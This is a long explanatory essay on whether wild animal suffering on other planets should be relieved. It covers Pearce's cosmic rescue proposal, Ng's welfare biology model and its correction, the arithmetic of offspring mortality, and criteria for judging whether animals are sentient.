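# Should Wild Animal Suffering on Other Planets Be Relieved? The Case for Intervention in Alien Ecosystems and the Objections to It

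## What is the case for helping wild animals, and why would it reach other planets?

If animals live on other planets, and their lives are as hard as those of many wild animals on Earth, should people help them once they have the means? The question comes from a small field of ethics that deals with wild animal suffering, which is the suffering of animals living outside human control, mostly from natural causes such as hunger, disease, parasites, weather and predators. Since the 1980s, some philosophers and at least one economist have argued that this suffering matters morally and that people have reason to reduce it. A few of them, above all the British philosopher David Pearce, say the same reason applies on any planet where animals suffer. Nobody has found life beyond Earth, so any claim about alien wild animals (sentient organisms that evolved on another planet and belong to no technological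 civilization) is either an inference from life here or a guess.

### The argument

Most versions come down to something like this:

1. Suffering is bad, whoever undergoes it.
2. Anyone who can prevent suffering without causing comparable harm has a pro tanto duty to do so, meaning a real duty that stronger considerations can outweigh.
3. Wild animals suffer greatly, and people can prevent some of that suffering without causing comparable harm.
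4. So people have a pro tanto duty to help wild animals.
5. The planet on which a sentient being evolved makes no moral difference in itself.
6. So if sentient animals on another planet suffer greatly, anyone who can relieve them without causing comparable harm has a pro tanto duty to do so.

Sentience here means the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A wet sparrow presumably feels bad in the cold, whereas a thermostat only reacts to it. Horta and Rozas (2024) point out in *Animals and Longtermism* that animal ethicists agree sentience is enough to make a being count morally, though philosophers still dispute whether anything else is enough. They add that a person who thinks a deer's pain matters less than an equal human pain must still give it some weight. Premise 1 therefore doesn't require full equality between species. It is also compatible with other values, so someone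 who values wild species for their own sake can accept it and count the loss of a species as a harm under premise 2.

That second premise resembles the principle Peter Singer used in 1972 to argue for famine relief, and people already act on it when they take an injured hawk to a vet. Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?*, a summary of a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, describes that impulse as a pro tanto obligation and then, like the paper, asks what happens when one applies it to whole populations. The proviso about comparable harm is easy to meet for one hawk but very hard to meet for an ecosystem, and much of the disagreement over wild animals is about this proviso.

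The evidence that wild animals suffer greatly comes partly from individual cases. Tomasik (2015), in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, collects examples from the zoological literature: a zebra that takes five or six minutes to suffocate in a lioness's jaws; birds with salmonella that shiver, lose weight and convulse over one to three days; and birds whose feet freeze to the branch in an ice storm. These cases cannot show how common such experiences are or how they compare with an animal's good days. Tomasik concedes that natural selection probably limits how bad ordinary life can feel, since a permanently traumatised animal functions poorly. But he sees no such limit on how bad dying can feel, because once death is certain, an animal's feelings no longer affect its reproduction.

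The clearest successes in helping wild animals are modest. Faunalytics mentions rabies vaccination, which has immunised some wild populations with relatively mild ecological disruption. That is enough to support premise 3, which is limited to "some", but nowhere near enough to show that anyone could relieve a whole biosphere, meaning all of a planet's living things and the systems that sustain them.

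The argument also does not depend on the much stronger premise that an ecosystem contains more suffering than enjoyment in total, known as the predominance of suffering. A gull with a broken wing has a claim to help even if its life is good on balance. The stronger premise matters when someone proposes eliminating an ecosystem rather than improving it.

Premise 5 extends the argument to other planets. Octopuses share ancestors with the rest of known life on Earth, but suppose biologists discovered that they descend from a separate origin of life. Nobody would conclude that boiling an octopus alive mattered less. A separate origin would not change what the pain is like for the octopus, and someone who already rejects species membership as a reason to ignore suffering will struggle to show that the planet an animal comes from is a better reason. The premise concerns only origin, however, and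 philosophers who deny a duty to distant animals usually appeal to something else, such as the absence of any relationship with them.

### How many die

Part of the case rests on arithmetic. High-fecundity species, which biologists often call r-selected, produce many more offspring than can survive to breed. In a population of constant size, each breeding pair leaves on average two offspring that go on to breed. If the pair produces *n* offspring over its lifetime, the other *n* − 2 die without breeding, a share of 1 − 2/*n*. If it produces 100, about 98 die before breeding, regardless of the cause.

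Tomasik quotes lifetime figures that Hapgood gave in 1979. Putting them into the formula gives the following.

| Animal | Offspring in a mother's lifetime | Average number that die without breeding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Pigeon | 150 | 148 | 98.7% |
| Mouse | 1,000 | 998 | 99.8% |
| Trout | 20,000 | 19,998 | 99.99% |
| Cod | 1,000,000 | 999,998 | 99.9998% |
| Oyster | 100,000,000 | 99,999,998 | 99.999998% |

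Rescue can change how surplus animals die, and sometimes how long they live first, but only fewer births can change how many of them there are. If wardens feed a herd of deer through a hard winter, more deer compete for the same food the next year, and once the population settles, the surplus is as large as before. In Faunalytics' example of feral cats, most kittens in an unmanaged colony die before adulthood, and programmes that trap, neuter and return the adults help by reducing the number of kittens.

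The arithmetic is close to a tautology, and it is easy to read too much into it. Animals that die without breeding don't always die young, since worker bees and unsuccessful bull seals can reach adulthood. Some animals also feel nothing when they die. A cod egg that a herring swallows an hour after spawning almost certainly feels nothing, and the oyster's hundred million offspring may not suffer at all. Tomasik addresses this difficulty by citing the European Food Safety Authority, which judged that most fish and amphibians are poorly developed when they hatch, but that species well developed at hatching have the potential for awareness some time before it. He infers that a nontrivial fraction of the young are conscious when they die. The inference is reasonable, but "nontrivial" could mean anything from one in a thousand to most of them, and the total amount of suffering depends heavily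 on that fraction.

The calculation does not depend on DNA or on Earth. It holds for any organisms that reproduce in pairs in a place with limited room, and for organisms that reproduce alone if the two is replaced with a one. But *n*, the number of young per pair, may differ on other planets. A planet whose animals had three young per pair would lose only a third of them before breeding.

### How the debate began

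Predation first came into animal ethics as an objection to animal rights. Critics argued that if a rabbit has a right to life, someone ought to protect it from the fox, and that because this is absurd, the rabbit has no such right. In 1984 the American philosopher Steve Sapontzis replied by accepting much of what the critics considered absurd. He argued that people should prevent predation where they can do so without causing as much suffering as they prevent. Where they can't, in his view, they have no duty to prevent it, but this doesn't undermine animal rights.

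In *Towards Welfare Biology*, Ng (1995), an economist then at Monash University in Australia, proposed a science to study the welfare of living things, which he defined as enjoyment minus suffering. Researchers would investigate which species are capable of welfare, whether their welfare is positive or negative, and whether anyone could greatly increase it. Ng also offered a mathematical argument that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature, but Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, later found an error in it. In an interview, Reducing Suffering's *Yew-Kwang Ng on Wild-Animal Suffering*, he ranked the 1995 paper above all his contributions to economics put together, at least for its potential to reduce suffering.

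The argument reached newspaper readers in September 2010, when the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan published *The Meat Eaters* in the *New York Times*. McMahan (2010) asked whether it would be right to arrange the gradual extinction of carnivorous species and replace them with new herbivorous ones, if that were possible. He was inclined to think that people have reason to want this, provided that it caused no ecological upheaval more harmful than predation itself. Readers tended to overlook this condition. In a reply to critics on the National Humanities Center's site (2010), McMahan stressed that his argument had been "explicitly conditional", and that the harm to weigh against the change included any value the world loses when a species dies out. Pearce, posting as davidpearce (2010) in the forum thread *McMahan on predation and intervention in nature*, welcomed the essay as the first in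 a mainstream print publication to call openly for phasing out predation, though McMahan had not gone that far.

Kyle Johannsen (2020), Oscar Horta (2022) and Catia Faria (2023) later wrote books defending a duty to help animals in the wild. These books shifted attention from predation, such as lions killing zebras, to the far more numerous animals that die soon after birth. They also made it harder to dismiss the duty as peculiar to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being. Johannsen, for example, argues mostly from what people owe to animals.

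### Pearce's cosmic rescue missions

Pearce's best-known work, *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), is a manifesto for using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He extended the idea to other planets in HedWeb's *Objections*, a page of replies to his critics, while answering a reader named Tom Murcko. Murcko had reasoned that if suffering should be abolished, it should be abolished everywhere, and people should spread through the universe to do so. But if the universe holds millions of intelligent species, he argued, some would be far cleverer than humans. They may share Pearce's aim, in which case they hardly need help. They may share the aim but prefer other means, in which case humans should defer to them. Or they may want something else entirely and have the power to get it. In each case, human efforts would make little difference beyond Earth.

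Pearce disputes the assumption that there are millions of such species. Searches of the sky have found no trace of any advanced civilization, and he tentatively concludes that there is none within reach: "It's up to us." Complex life without technology may exist within reach, and it would be as helpless against its own suffering as every species on Earth except humans. To reach it, he suggests von Neumann probes, autonomous robots that build copies of themselves from local materials as they travel. Engineers and futurists had discussed such machines for exploration and settlement, but Pearce would send them on a "mercy mission". He expects the work to take millions of years, perhaps tens of millions, in a galaxy of some 400 billion stars.

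He also gives reasons to think that methods developed on Earth would work elsewhere. Early life probably needs carbon and liquid water. Once life becomes multicellular, he argues, a nervous system that sorts events into pleasant and unpleasant is an efficient way to control a moving body. Since few kinds of habitat can support such life, evolution may repeatedly produce similar solutions. "That's a lot of ifs", he admits, and he concedes that nobody could detect these animals with current technology. He claims only a "presumptive case" for ending such suffering wherever it occurs.

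Pearce insists that none of this requires a new moral theory. A person who sees a toddler drowning pulls the child out without first working out what the child's grandchildren might do, and he regards a cosmic rescue mission as the same precept on a larger scale. The comparison supports a duty to help more than it supports the mission itself, because the toddler's rescuer knows what a child is, can see that this one is drowning, and has good reason to think that pulling the child out will help. People using a probe in orbit around an unfamiliar planet would have to learn the equivalent of all this from scratch.

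### Evolved, seeded and simulated nature

Readers often confuse Pearce's proposal with two separate worries about animals in space. The first is that people might start new biospheres, either by terraforming, which means altering a planet such as Mars until organisms from Earth can live there, or by directed panspermia, which means deliberately sending microbes to lifeless planets so that life may evolve. The second is that people might simulate nature. Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, imagines future people building virtual forests, for pleasure or research, with animals whose digital brains are detailed enough to suffer.

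Most of the academic work is about seeding other planets with life. O'Brien (2021), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that suffering would predictably prevail on a seeded planet because of structural features of natural selection. O'Brien also argues that anyone who creates sentient beings takes on duties towards them, and that someone who sends out a capsule of microbes could never fulfil those duties. Horta and Rozas likewise treat panspermia as a way of multiplying wild animal suffering.

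These writers rely on a weaker moral premise than Pearce does. Someone who recognises no duty to help strangers can still agree that it is wrong to create a new world of suffering, and can avoid doing so by not sending microbes to other planets. Designers of a virtual forest can avoid it even more easily, because they can leave out the pain. If a biosphere evolved on its own, however, nobody caused its suffering and holding back would not end it, so only a duty to aid could give people a reason to interfere. O'Brien's claim about the duties of creators does not apply to such a biosphere, but his claim about natural selection may, because if it is true of microbes from Earth, it may also be true of life that began elsewhere. The rest of the discussion concerns biospheres that evolved on their own.

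### The search for alien life in late 2026

The evidence for life is ambiguous even at the best candidate sites. On Mars, NASA's Perseverance rover has a sample from a rock named Cheyava Falls, which the agency announced in September 2025 as a potential sign of ancient microbes. Space Daily's *In September 2025, NASA announced that a Perseverance sample* (2026) notes that this is not a detection of life. Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, reports complex organic molecules that could come from life or from ordinary chemistry. Only samples brought to Earth can settle which, and that will take years. NASA dropped its earlier plan to fetch them after the cost reached $11 billion, and Anderson (2026), in *Mars Sample Return*, expects the final report of a new planning study in the winter of 2027–2028. China plans to launch its own mission, Tianwen-3,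 in 2028 and return samples in 2031, according to Smith (2026), in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*. Among planets of other stars, the debate is mostly about whether the air of K2-18 b contains dimethyl sulfide, a gas that on Earth comes largely from marine microbes. Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026), in *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, found hints of complex molecules on K2-18 b and two similar planets but on none of the other seven, which makes an instrument fault less likely. They say that identifying the molecules, and telling a living source from a lifeless one, will take more observations. Madhusudhan also led the team that first reported the gas there, and *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) accounts for the planet without it. TRAPPIST-1 e, a rocky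 planet at a distance from its star where water could be liquid, has so far shown a featureless spectrum, which fits a planet with no air but also one with a heavy atmosphere or high cloud, according to *The Effects of M Star Age Dependent Ultraviolet Emission* (2026).

Even a confirmed detection of life on Mars or K2-18 b would most likely be of microbes, or of a gas that microbes make. On Earth, microbes were the only life for most of the planet's history before the first animals appeared.

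## Would natural selection make suffering predominate on any planet with animals?

Suppose that microbes on some planet have given rise to animals. Until a probe arrives, theory and the example of Earth are the only guides to how those animals live, and some philosophers think these are enough to predict that the animals mostly suffer. The prediction needs five claims:

1. Life on the planet evolves by natural selection.
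2. Some organisms there eat others, or live off them as parasites.
3. Many offspring die young.
4. Some organisms are sentient.
5. The sentient ones suffer more, in total, than they enjoy.

Theory makes the claim about natural selection nearly certain. Whether suffering exceeds enjoyment is unknown even for Earth.

### What follows from selection alone

Natural selection occurs wherever offspring resemble their parents, individuals differ, and some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. These conditions don't depend on DNA, carbon or water, and Darwin developed the theory without knowing about genes. Evolutionary biologists who have applied it to alien life argue that anything people would recognise as alive must be a product of natural selection. An eye or a limb has many parts that work together, and selection is the only known process that builds such things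 without a designer. The possible exceptions are minor. A molecule that copied itself perfectly could not improve, because its copies would never vary, and one that made too many copying errors would not last long. An artificial organism might not have evolved itself, but it would have been made by organisms that had.

The same biologists argue that a complex alien would probably consist of parts whose ancestors once lived independently. On Earth, the big jumps in complexity, which biologists call major transitions, came when things that used to reproduce separately began to reproduce only together: genes in genomes, cells in bodies, insects in colonies with a queen. These transitions require the parts to stop competing with one another. Cells in an animal's body can do this because the body grows from a single cell, so they all carry the same genes, and a liver cell that supports the sperm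 or eggs helps pass on its own genes. A complex alien would probably have a similar bottleneck at each level that keeps its parts from competing.

This is a prediction about alien bodies, but nobody can deduce from it what the organism eats, how many young it has or whether it feels anything. Selection theory doesn't even predict that complex organisms will appear. It does imply that an individual that dies without breeding isn't necessarily an evolutionary failure. A worker termite that never breeds can still pass on her genes by helping her mother produce more brothers and sisters. On a planet where colonies had merged into societies of colonies, most individuals might die without breeding and still succeed in evolutionary terms.

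### Scarcity and antagonism

In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, O'Brien attributes suffering to structural features of natural selection, including scarcity and antagonism.

Scarcity is the easier of the two to derive. A population that grows by 1% per generation becomes about 21,000 times larger in a thousand generations, which is a short time in evolution. Hunger, disease, predators, a shortage of nesting places, a fall in births or something else has to stop that growth. Selection works against animals that hold back for the good of the population, because those that don't hold back leave more descendants. Some restraint helps an animal leave more descendants, as when a bird lays fewer eggs in a bad year and raises more chicks over its lifetime. But a lineage that produced exactly enough young to replace itself would shrink after the first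 run of accidents and have no way to recover. Some surplus is therefore almost inevitable on any planet. Its size and how early the surplus animals die depend on the species, which on Earth range from lions, which have a few cubs at a time, to oysters, which release millions of eggs.

Scarcity may also be less unpleasant than it sounds. *Natural and artificial selection and suffering and well-being*, a paper on animal behaviour, notes that wild animals without a territory or nesting site don't develop stereotypic behaviour, such as the repetitive pacing of some caged animals. Wild animals may have adapted, to some degree, to lacking these resources.

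The case for expecting antagonism on other planets is that any organism's body contains energy and nutrients that another organism could take instead of gathering its own. Mutations that help organisms feed on others will therefore tend to spread. This reasoning doesn't depend on Earth's chemistry, and predation and parasitism have evolved many times here, although always among related organisms in one biosphere. But being eaten is bad only for an organism that can feel. If every animal on a planet grazed on something like grass, there would be plenty of antagonism, but no animal would eat another. The animals would still produce more young than could survive, so more of them would die of hunger or disease than on a planet with predators.

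Where predators exist, most of the experience on the planet is likely to belong to their prey. *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (Gloor, 2026) explains that animals lose much of the energy in their food before anything eats them, so a given amount of prey can support only a smaller amount of predator. This limit applies whatever chemistry life on the planet uses.

### The argument that selection favours pain itself

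On O'Brien's account, suffering comes from the competition that selection produces. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a philosophical manuscript, argues that selection favours pain more directly, because pain teaches animals to avoid injury and illness. Animals that hurt when they are injured or ill therefore outbreed animals that don't. The manuscript cites experimental evidence that punishment generally guides behaviour better than reward does. Missing a reward can also cause frustration, which is unpleasant in itself, whereas avoiding a punishment brings little enjoyment. On this view, pain is also simple enough to arise without unusual luck.

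The manuscript is about planets that people might seed with life. One of its arguments, that the animals would descend from organisms taken from Earth, applies only to those planets. Its argument about pain, if right, also applies to planets where life began independently.

It is less clear how much the argument proves. Plants and bacteria respond to damage apparently without feeling anything, so avoiding harm doesn't require pain. Pearce's suggestion that feelings are an efficient way to control a moving body would help explain why animals feel pain anyway, but it is a conjecture. The claim that avoiding harm brings little enjoyment is also doubtful. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, point out that unpleasant feelings often come paired with pleasant ones. For example, an animal that feels bad when it is cold feels good when it curls up in its den.

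The effectiveness of punishment may even be a reason to expect less pain. If one burn teaches an animal to avoid fire, it doesn't need to be burned again, whereas it has to be drawn to food every day. A more powerful signal can teach an animal while taking up less of its time. So the argument gives a fair reason to expect pain wherever there are animals that learn from experience, but it doesn't show that pain would outweigh pleasure. The author concludes only that some suffering comparable to that on Earth would probably appear.

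### Ng's model

Ng tried to derive the balance itself. His informal reason was that most species have large broods and that an animal that dies before mating probably has a bad life. He then built a model in which feelings are rewards and penalties that cost the body something to produce. It uses these quantities:

- *n* is the number of animals that fail to breed for each one that succeeds. (It is no longer the number of young per pair. A pair with 202 young, two of which go on to breed, has *n* = 100.)
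- *E* is the enjoyment of one successful animal, and C_E is what it costs to produce.
- *S* is the suffering of one failing animal, and C_S is what it costs to produce.

Feelings might burden an animal by using energy or brain chemicals, or by distracting it when they are strong. Ng assumed that suffering and enjoyment of equal intensity impose the same burden, so one curve relates burden to feeling for both. He also assumed that this curve is concave, meaning that each extra unit of burden produces less additional feeling than the one before.

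In the model, selection favours the widest gap between how success feels and how failure feels. It therefore maximises *E* + *S* for a given total cost, C_E + *n*C_S. The suffering term has *n* in front of it because *n* animals pay that cost for every one that pays the cost of enjoyment. At the optimum,

nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S)

where E′ and S′ are the extra feeling that one more unit of cost would buy. With *n* = 100, an extra unit spent on the suffering of each failing animal uses up as much as 100 extra units spent on the enjoyment of the one that succeeds. It is worth spending only if it buys 100 times as much feeling. On a concave curve that happens where little has gone into suffering so far, so C_S ends up well below C_E. The more often animals of a species fail, the less each failure hurts, which Ng described as a kind of God-made fairness between species.

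There are still *n* failures for every success, so total suffering is *nS* and total enjoyment is *E*. Ng argued from a diagram that *nS* must exceed *E* whenever the curve is concave, a claim he called the Buddhist Premise.

### The error, and how much depends on it

Concavity turned out not to be enough, as Groff and Ng showed with a counterexample. Let feeling equal cost raised to some power *a*, so that E = C_E^a and S = C_S^a. This curve is concave for every *a* between 0 and 1. Putting it into the equilibrium condition gives

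C_E / C_S = n^(1/(1−a))

and raising both sides to the power *a* gives

E / S = n^(a/(1−a))

so the ratio of total suffering to total enjoyment is

nS / E = n^((1−2a)/(1−a))

The table works this out for three values of *a*, using the offspring figures for lions and cod that Tomasik quotes.

| Failures per success (*n*) | *a* = 1/3 | *a* = 1/2 | *a* = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (lion) | 3 | 1 | 1/81 |
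| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| about 500,000 (cod) | about 700 | 1 | about 1/250 billion |

If a species has 100 failures per success, it has ten times as much suffering as enjoyment when *a* is 1/3, but ten thousand times as much enjoyment as suffering when *a* is 3/4. Larger broods increase suffering relative to enjoyment when *a* is below one half and reduce it when *a* is above. Within this model, large numbers of early deaths, which seemed to be the best evidence that suffering predominates, are therefore not enough to show that it does.

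The general condition follows from the equilibrium equation, in which *n* equals S′/E′. Substituting this into *nS* > *E* gives SS′ > EE′. Each side is half the slope of the squared function, the left at C_S and the right at C_E. Since C_S is smaller than C_E, suffering must exceed enjoyment if the squared function is concave, meaning that its slope falls as cost rises. For C^a the square is C^(2a), which is concave only when *a* is below one half. Biologists have no data on whether the real function meets this condition.

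Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic curve, ln(αC + 1), where C is the resources a feeling uses and α measures how much feeling each unit of resources produces. They gave each animal an average amount *M* of resources for feelings. With this curve, whether suffering exceeds enjoyment depends on α times *M*. With *n* = 100, their formulas put total suffering at about a fifth of total enjoyment when αM is 1, and at about 27 times total enjoyment when αM is 10. If a larger *M* means more intense experiences, animals with more intense experiences would tend to suffer more than they enjoy. They warn that larger animals may also need more resources to produce the same feeling, which would lower α and could cancel the effect.

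Groff and Ng chose a logarithm partly because of how people perceive differences. The difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres is about as noticeable as that between lines of 100 and 110. Reported life satisfaction also rises roughly with the logarithm of income. But these findings concern how judgements change with line length or income, while the model depends on how a feeling changes with the biological resources it uses. Groff and Ng offer the findings only as parallels and conclude that people should be agnostic about whether nature contains more suffering or enjoyment.

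The correction has spread more slowly than the original result. Veit and Browning complain in *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals* (2021) that Ng's paper contained no empirical data and that writers on wild animals still repeat its conclusion.

Even in the corrected model, only animals that succeed feel enjoyment and only those that fail suffer. But a fox cub that dies at three months may have played every day until then. Success can also be unpleasant. *Natural and artificial selection and suffering and well-being* mentions that fitter animals may be worse off because they work harder to feed more young. Groff and Ng acknowledge that the ratio of failures to successes may not be what matters if feelings evolved mainly to regulate mood, or to focus attention on threats and opportunities.

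### Turtles, hunger and chronic pain

Some people took the correction as reassuring because, if failure hurts less where it is common, the countless fry and hatchlings may suffer very little. Gloor calls this the Evening Out Argument and compares suffering to an alarm, which can be very loud if it rarely sounds but is too wasteful if it sounds all the time. He wrote his critique for non-experts who might rely on the idea too heavily. Groff, whom he quotes, agrees that such reasoning "deserves relatively low epistemic weight".

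Gloor's best example compares mayflies with sea turtles. An adult mayfly mates and dies within a day or two, so it has little use for pain that would make it look after an injured leg. Gloor finds it plausible that mayflies suffer less from injuries than longer-lived animals do. A turtle hatchling is also very likely to die soon, but if it survives, it may need the same flippers for another 50 to 80 years. All breeding turtles were once hatchlings that survived, and they benefited from pain for decades afterwards. On this view, suffering depends on how useful pain is to the survivors. The model leaves this out, so it gives the same result for a mayfly and a turtle with the same *n*.

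Browning and Veit suggest that young animals might be spared suffering because a complex brain needs a lot of energy, and being able to suffer gives larvae little advantage if luck determines which of them survive. Gloor doubts that evolution would delay the capacity for pain until the most dangerous stage had passed. But animals develop many abilities late, including the ability to breed, so a delay is possible in principle. Whether selection would favor it depends on how much the young animal's own reactions affect its chances of survival. A turtle hatchling crossing a beach among hungry birds can presumably gain something by flinching and hurrying, while a fish larva drifting through the plankton may gain almost nothing. Browning and Veit's argument is therefore more plausible for the larva, whose sentience is also more doubtful in the first place.

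The alarm comparison suits events that teach a lesson, such as a burn or a lost fight, but it fits hunger and fear less well. Hunger is an ongoing state whose function is to make an animal look for food now, and an animal that got used to it would stop looking. Likewise, prey that got used to fear in places where predators hunt would stop watching for them. Gloor expects ongoing states to be negative more often than positive, because there are many more ways for a body to be out of order than to be working well.

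He argues persuasively that hunger won't fade merely because it is common. But hunger could persist without feeling very bad, since a mild appetite is enough to send a well-fed dog to its bowl. The pleasure of eating also has to be renewed at every meal, so whatever stops hunger from fading should preserve that pleasure too.

Chronic suffering gives him a stronger argument, because it doesn't assume that selection has tuned anything. An animal can't groom away a worm in its gut, and the worm often does best if its host stays alive, so the discomfort can last a long time. Arthritis in old animals has little effect on how many young they leave, so selection does little to prevent it. There seems to be no common positive counterpart. An animal in constant pain can often still breed, but one in constant bliss would probably neglect to feed or watch for danger. Most wild animals die too young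 to get arthritis, but parasites infest the young as well.

Gloor also questions whether the wiring of pleasure and pain is close to optimal. Evolution can only modify what already exists, which is why people have bad backs inherited from ancestors that walked on four legs. When the climate or the local diseases change faster than animals can adapt, most changes will be for the worse. He advises either remaining uncertain about the overall balance or looking closely at the lives of representative animals.

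### The case for good lives

Philosophers who expect suffering to predominate have mostly listed the ways in which wild animals suffer. Browning and Veit object that nobody can tell whether suffering outweighs pleasure by considering only the suffering. They argue that deaths in the wild are often less bad than they look, that ordinary days contain many small pleasures, and that survivors' long lives can make up for a great many short ones.

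Predators usually kill quickly, because prey that struggles may escape. Even an animal eaten alive may feel less pain than an onlooker imagines. The explorer David Livingstone described being caught by a lion as dreamy, and he noticed his injuries only after he had escaped. In one experiment, rats exposed to a cat became less sensitive to painful stimuli. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave them naltrexone, which blocks opioids, so the rats' own opioids had evidently been dulling the pain. Browning and Veit think this makes evolutionary sense, since pain mostly helps an animal avoid harm and recover from it, and could hinder its escape.

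This counts against Tomasik's view that nothing in evolution limits how bad dying can feel, but only for some deaths. Human survivors report anything from numbness to extreme pain and terror, and those who die can't report what they felt. A burst of opioids during an attack doesn't help an animal that takes a week to starve. Browning and Veit reply that slow deaths are usually less intense, and still short compared with the life that came before. A week of starving is short compared with an elephant's life, but not compared with the life of a tadpole that hatched the previous week.

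From daily life, they mention warmth, rest, food, play, exploration, company and, for birds, song. They also suggest that being alive may itself feel mildly good, a "joy of living" that would lead an animal to value its life and try to prolong it. Gloor expects almost the opposite, that an animal's background states lean towards discomfort because discomfort motivates it to act. Either trait would be useful, and nobody has found a way to tell which one animals have.

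The evidence on fear is better, though hard to interpret. When predators are nearby, prey animals breed less and feed in different places, and these changes disappear when people keep the predators out. Browning and Veit accept this but point out that an animal can be cautious without feeling afraid. They add that chronic stress weakens the immune system, so selection should limit it. Laboratory rats and mice show lasting anxiety after experimenters expose them to predators, but these animals have almost no control over whether they escape.

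Their reply about large broods uses a calculation that Horta made for the Atlantic cod. A cod can lay two million eggs, and in a stable population two of the young reach adulthood. Horta assumed that a tenth of the eggs hatch, gave each of the young a 10% chance of being sentient, and supposed that each sentient one suffers for 10 seconds before it dies. That makes 200,000 seconds of suffering, or about 2.3 days. Browning and Veit set this against the lives of the two survivors, at 16 years each. They rate the suffering at the maximum of 100 and the survivors' lives at only 0.1, barely above neutral. The survivors' 11,680 days are then worth 11.7 days of the most intense pleasure, about five times the suffering. (They say more than eight times, but their figures give five.)

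This estimate is a good reply to anyone who thinks the number of deaths settles the matter, but it is very sensitive to its assumptions. If each dying fish suffered for a minute instead of 10 seconds, suffering would predominate. If an adult cod's life were neutral, nothing would offset the suffering.

The calculation also assumes that a very long stretch of faint contentment makes up for short agonies in other fish. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* objects that people who agree that pleasure can outweigh suffering still disagree about how much pleasure it takes, and that some think no amount makes up for the worst agony. The paper holds that the case for a positive balance justifies uncertainty at best. Browning and Veit don't claim much more for it, saying that without better ways of measuring welfare in the wild, the debate "cannot go beyond trading of intuitions".

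### What would hold on another planet

Natural selection and some surplus of young should occur on any planet with animals, because both follow from imperfect copying in a place with limited room. On general grounds, predation and parasitism would probably occur too. We cannot predict brood sizes or lifespans from theory, and the figures from Earth show only what is possible.

Earth is the only planet known to have sentient animals, and it is a biased sample. Only sentient beings can ask how common sentience is, so at least one sentient species must have evolved wherever anyone asks. Earth would look the same whether sentience arose on almost every living planet or on one in a billion. This bias doesn't affect predictions about planets that already have sentient animals, but it matters a great deal when estimating how many such planets there are.

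Nobody has measured the balance of suffering and enjoyment on Earth, so there is not even "a sample of one" for it. O'Brien and the manuscript's author both reason that, with no other biosphere to go on, people should expect new ones to resemble Earth's. That is sensible, but it means the uncertainty about Earth applies to other planets too. *To seed or not to seed* (Soryl and Sandberg 2025) takes the risk of vast suffering on seeded planets seriously, but holds that nobody can yet predict how such planets would turn out in the long run.

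In the formula for *nS*/*E*, only *a* determines whether the ratio is above or below 1, while *n* affects how far it is from 1. If *a* reflects something general about how bodies produce feelings, the ratio would fall on the same side of 1 on every planet with animals, and careful measurements on Earth would be evidence about all of them. If *a* depends on accidents of chemistry and ancestry, suffering might predominate on some planets and enjoyment on others, and people would have to examine each planet separately.

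## How could anyone tell whether alien organisms suffer?

Anyone looking for suffering on another planet would first have to find out whether anything there can feel, which biologists haven't settled even for prawns. Nobody can observe another animal's feelings directly, and much of the indirect evidence depends on the animal being related to us.

### How biologists infer feeling on Earth

Unlike people, other mammals can't report their pain, but their brains follow the same plan as ours, including a neocortex, the six-layered sheet of tissue that scientists link most closely to experience in humans. Birds have a structure with similar connections, and there is wide agreement that they feel too. Fish have nothing that closely resembles it, and a few scientists still doubt that they feel. The ancestors of crabs and octopuses split from ours more than 500 million years ago, so we can learn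 very little about whether they feel by comparing their brains with ours. Kinship matters because mechanisms that two animals inherited from the same ancestor plausibly work in similar ways in both, as Peter Singer explains in *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (Nautilus, 2017).

An organism with an unfamiliar brain may still feel. An octopus's eye has a very different structure from a mammal's, but the octopus can still see. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, use this comparison to argue that we must rely more on behaviour when judging whether our distant relatives are sentient. They also distinguish pain from nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli by specialised nerve cells, which can happen without feeling. For example, a person's hand starts to pull away from a hot stove before the person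 feels pain. In one experiment they describe, severed octopus arms pulled away from pinches and acid but not from a gentle touch.

Their review for the British government covers more than 300 studies and applies eight criteria. For each criterion, the team stated how confident it was that a group of animals meets it.

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receptors for harmful stimuli | Very high | High |
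| 2. Brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high |
| 3. Nerve pathways from the receptors to those regions | High | Low |
| 4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own equivalents change the response to harm | High | Very high |
| 5. Trade-offs between avoiding harm and gaining a reward | Medium | Low |
| 6. Flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound | Very high | Very high |
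| 7. Learning to link harm with a neutral signal, or new ways to avoid it | Very high | High |
| 8. Seeking out painkillers or anaesthetics when injured | High | Very low |

If the team has high or very high confidence that an animal meets seven of the eight criteria, it counts the evidence of sentience as very strong. If the animal meets five with that confidence, the evidence is strong. The evidence is very strong for octopuses and strong for true crabs. Low confidence means that the evidence is thin, and the team found no criterion that any of these animals clearly failed. Laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any. No single criterion is decisive, and the team calls the grading a rule of thumb.

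### Shells, shocks and sore antennae

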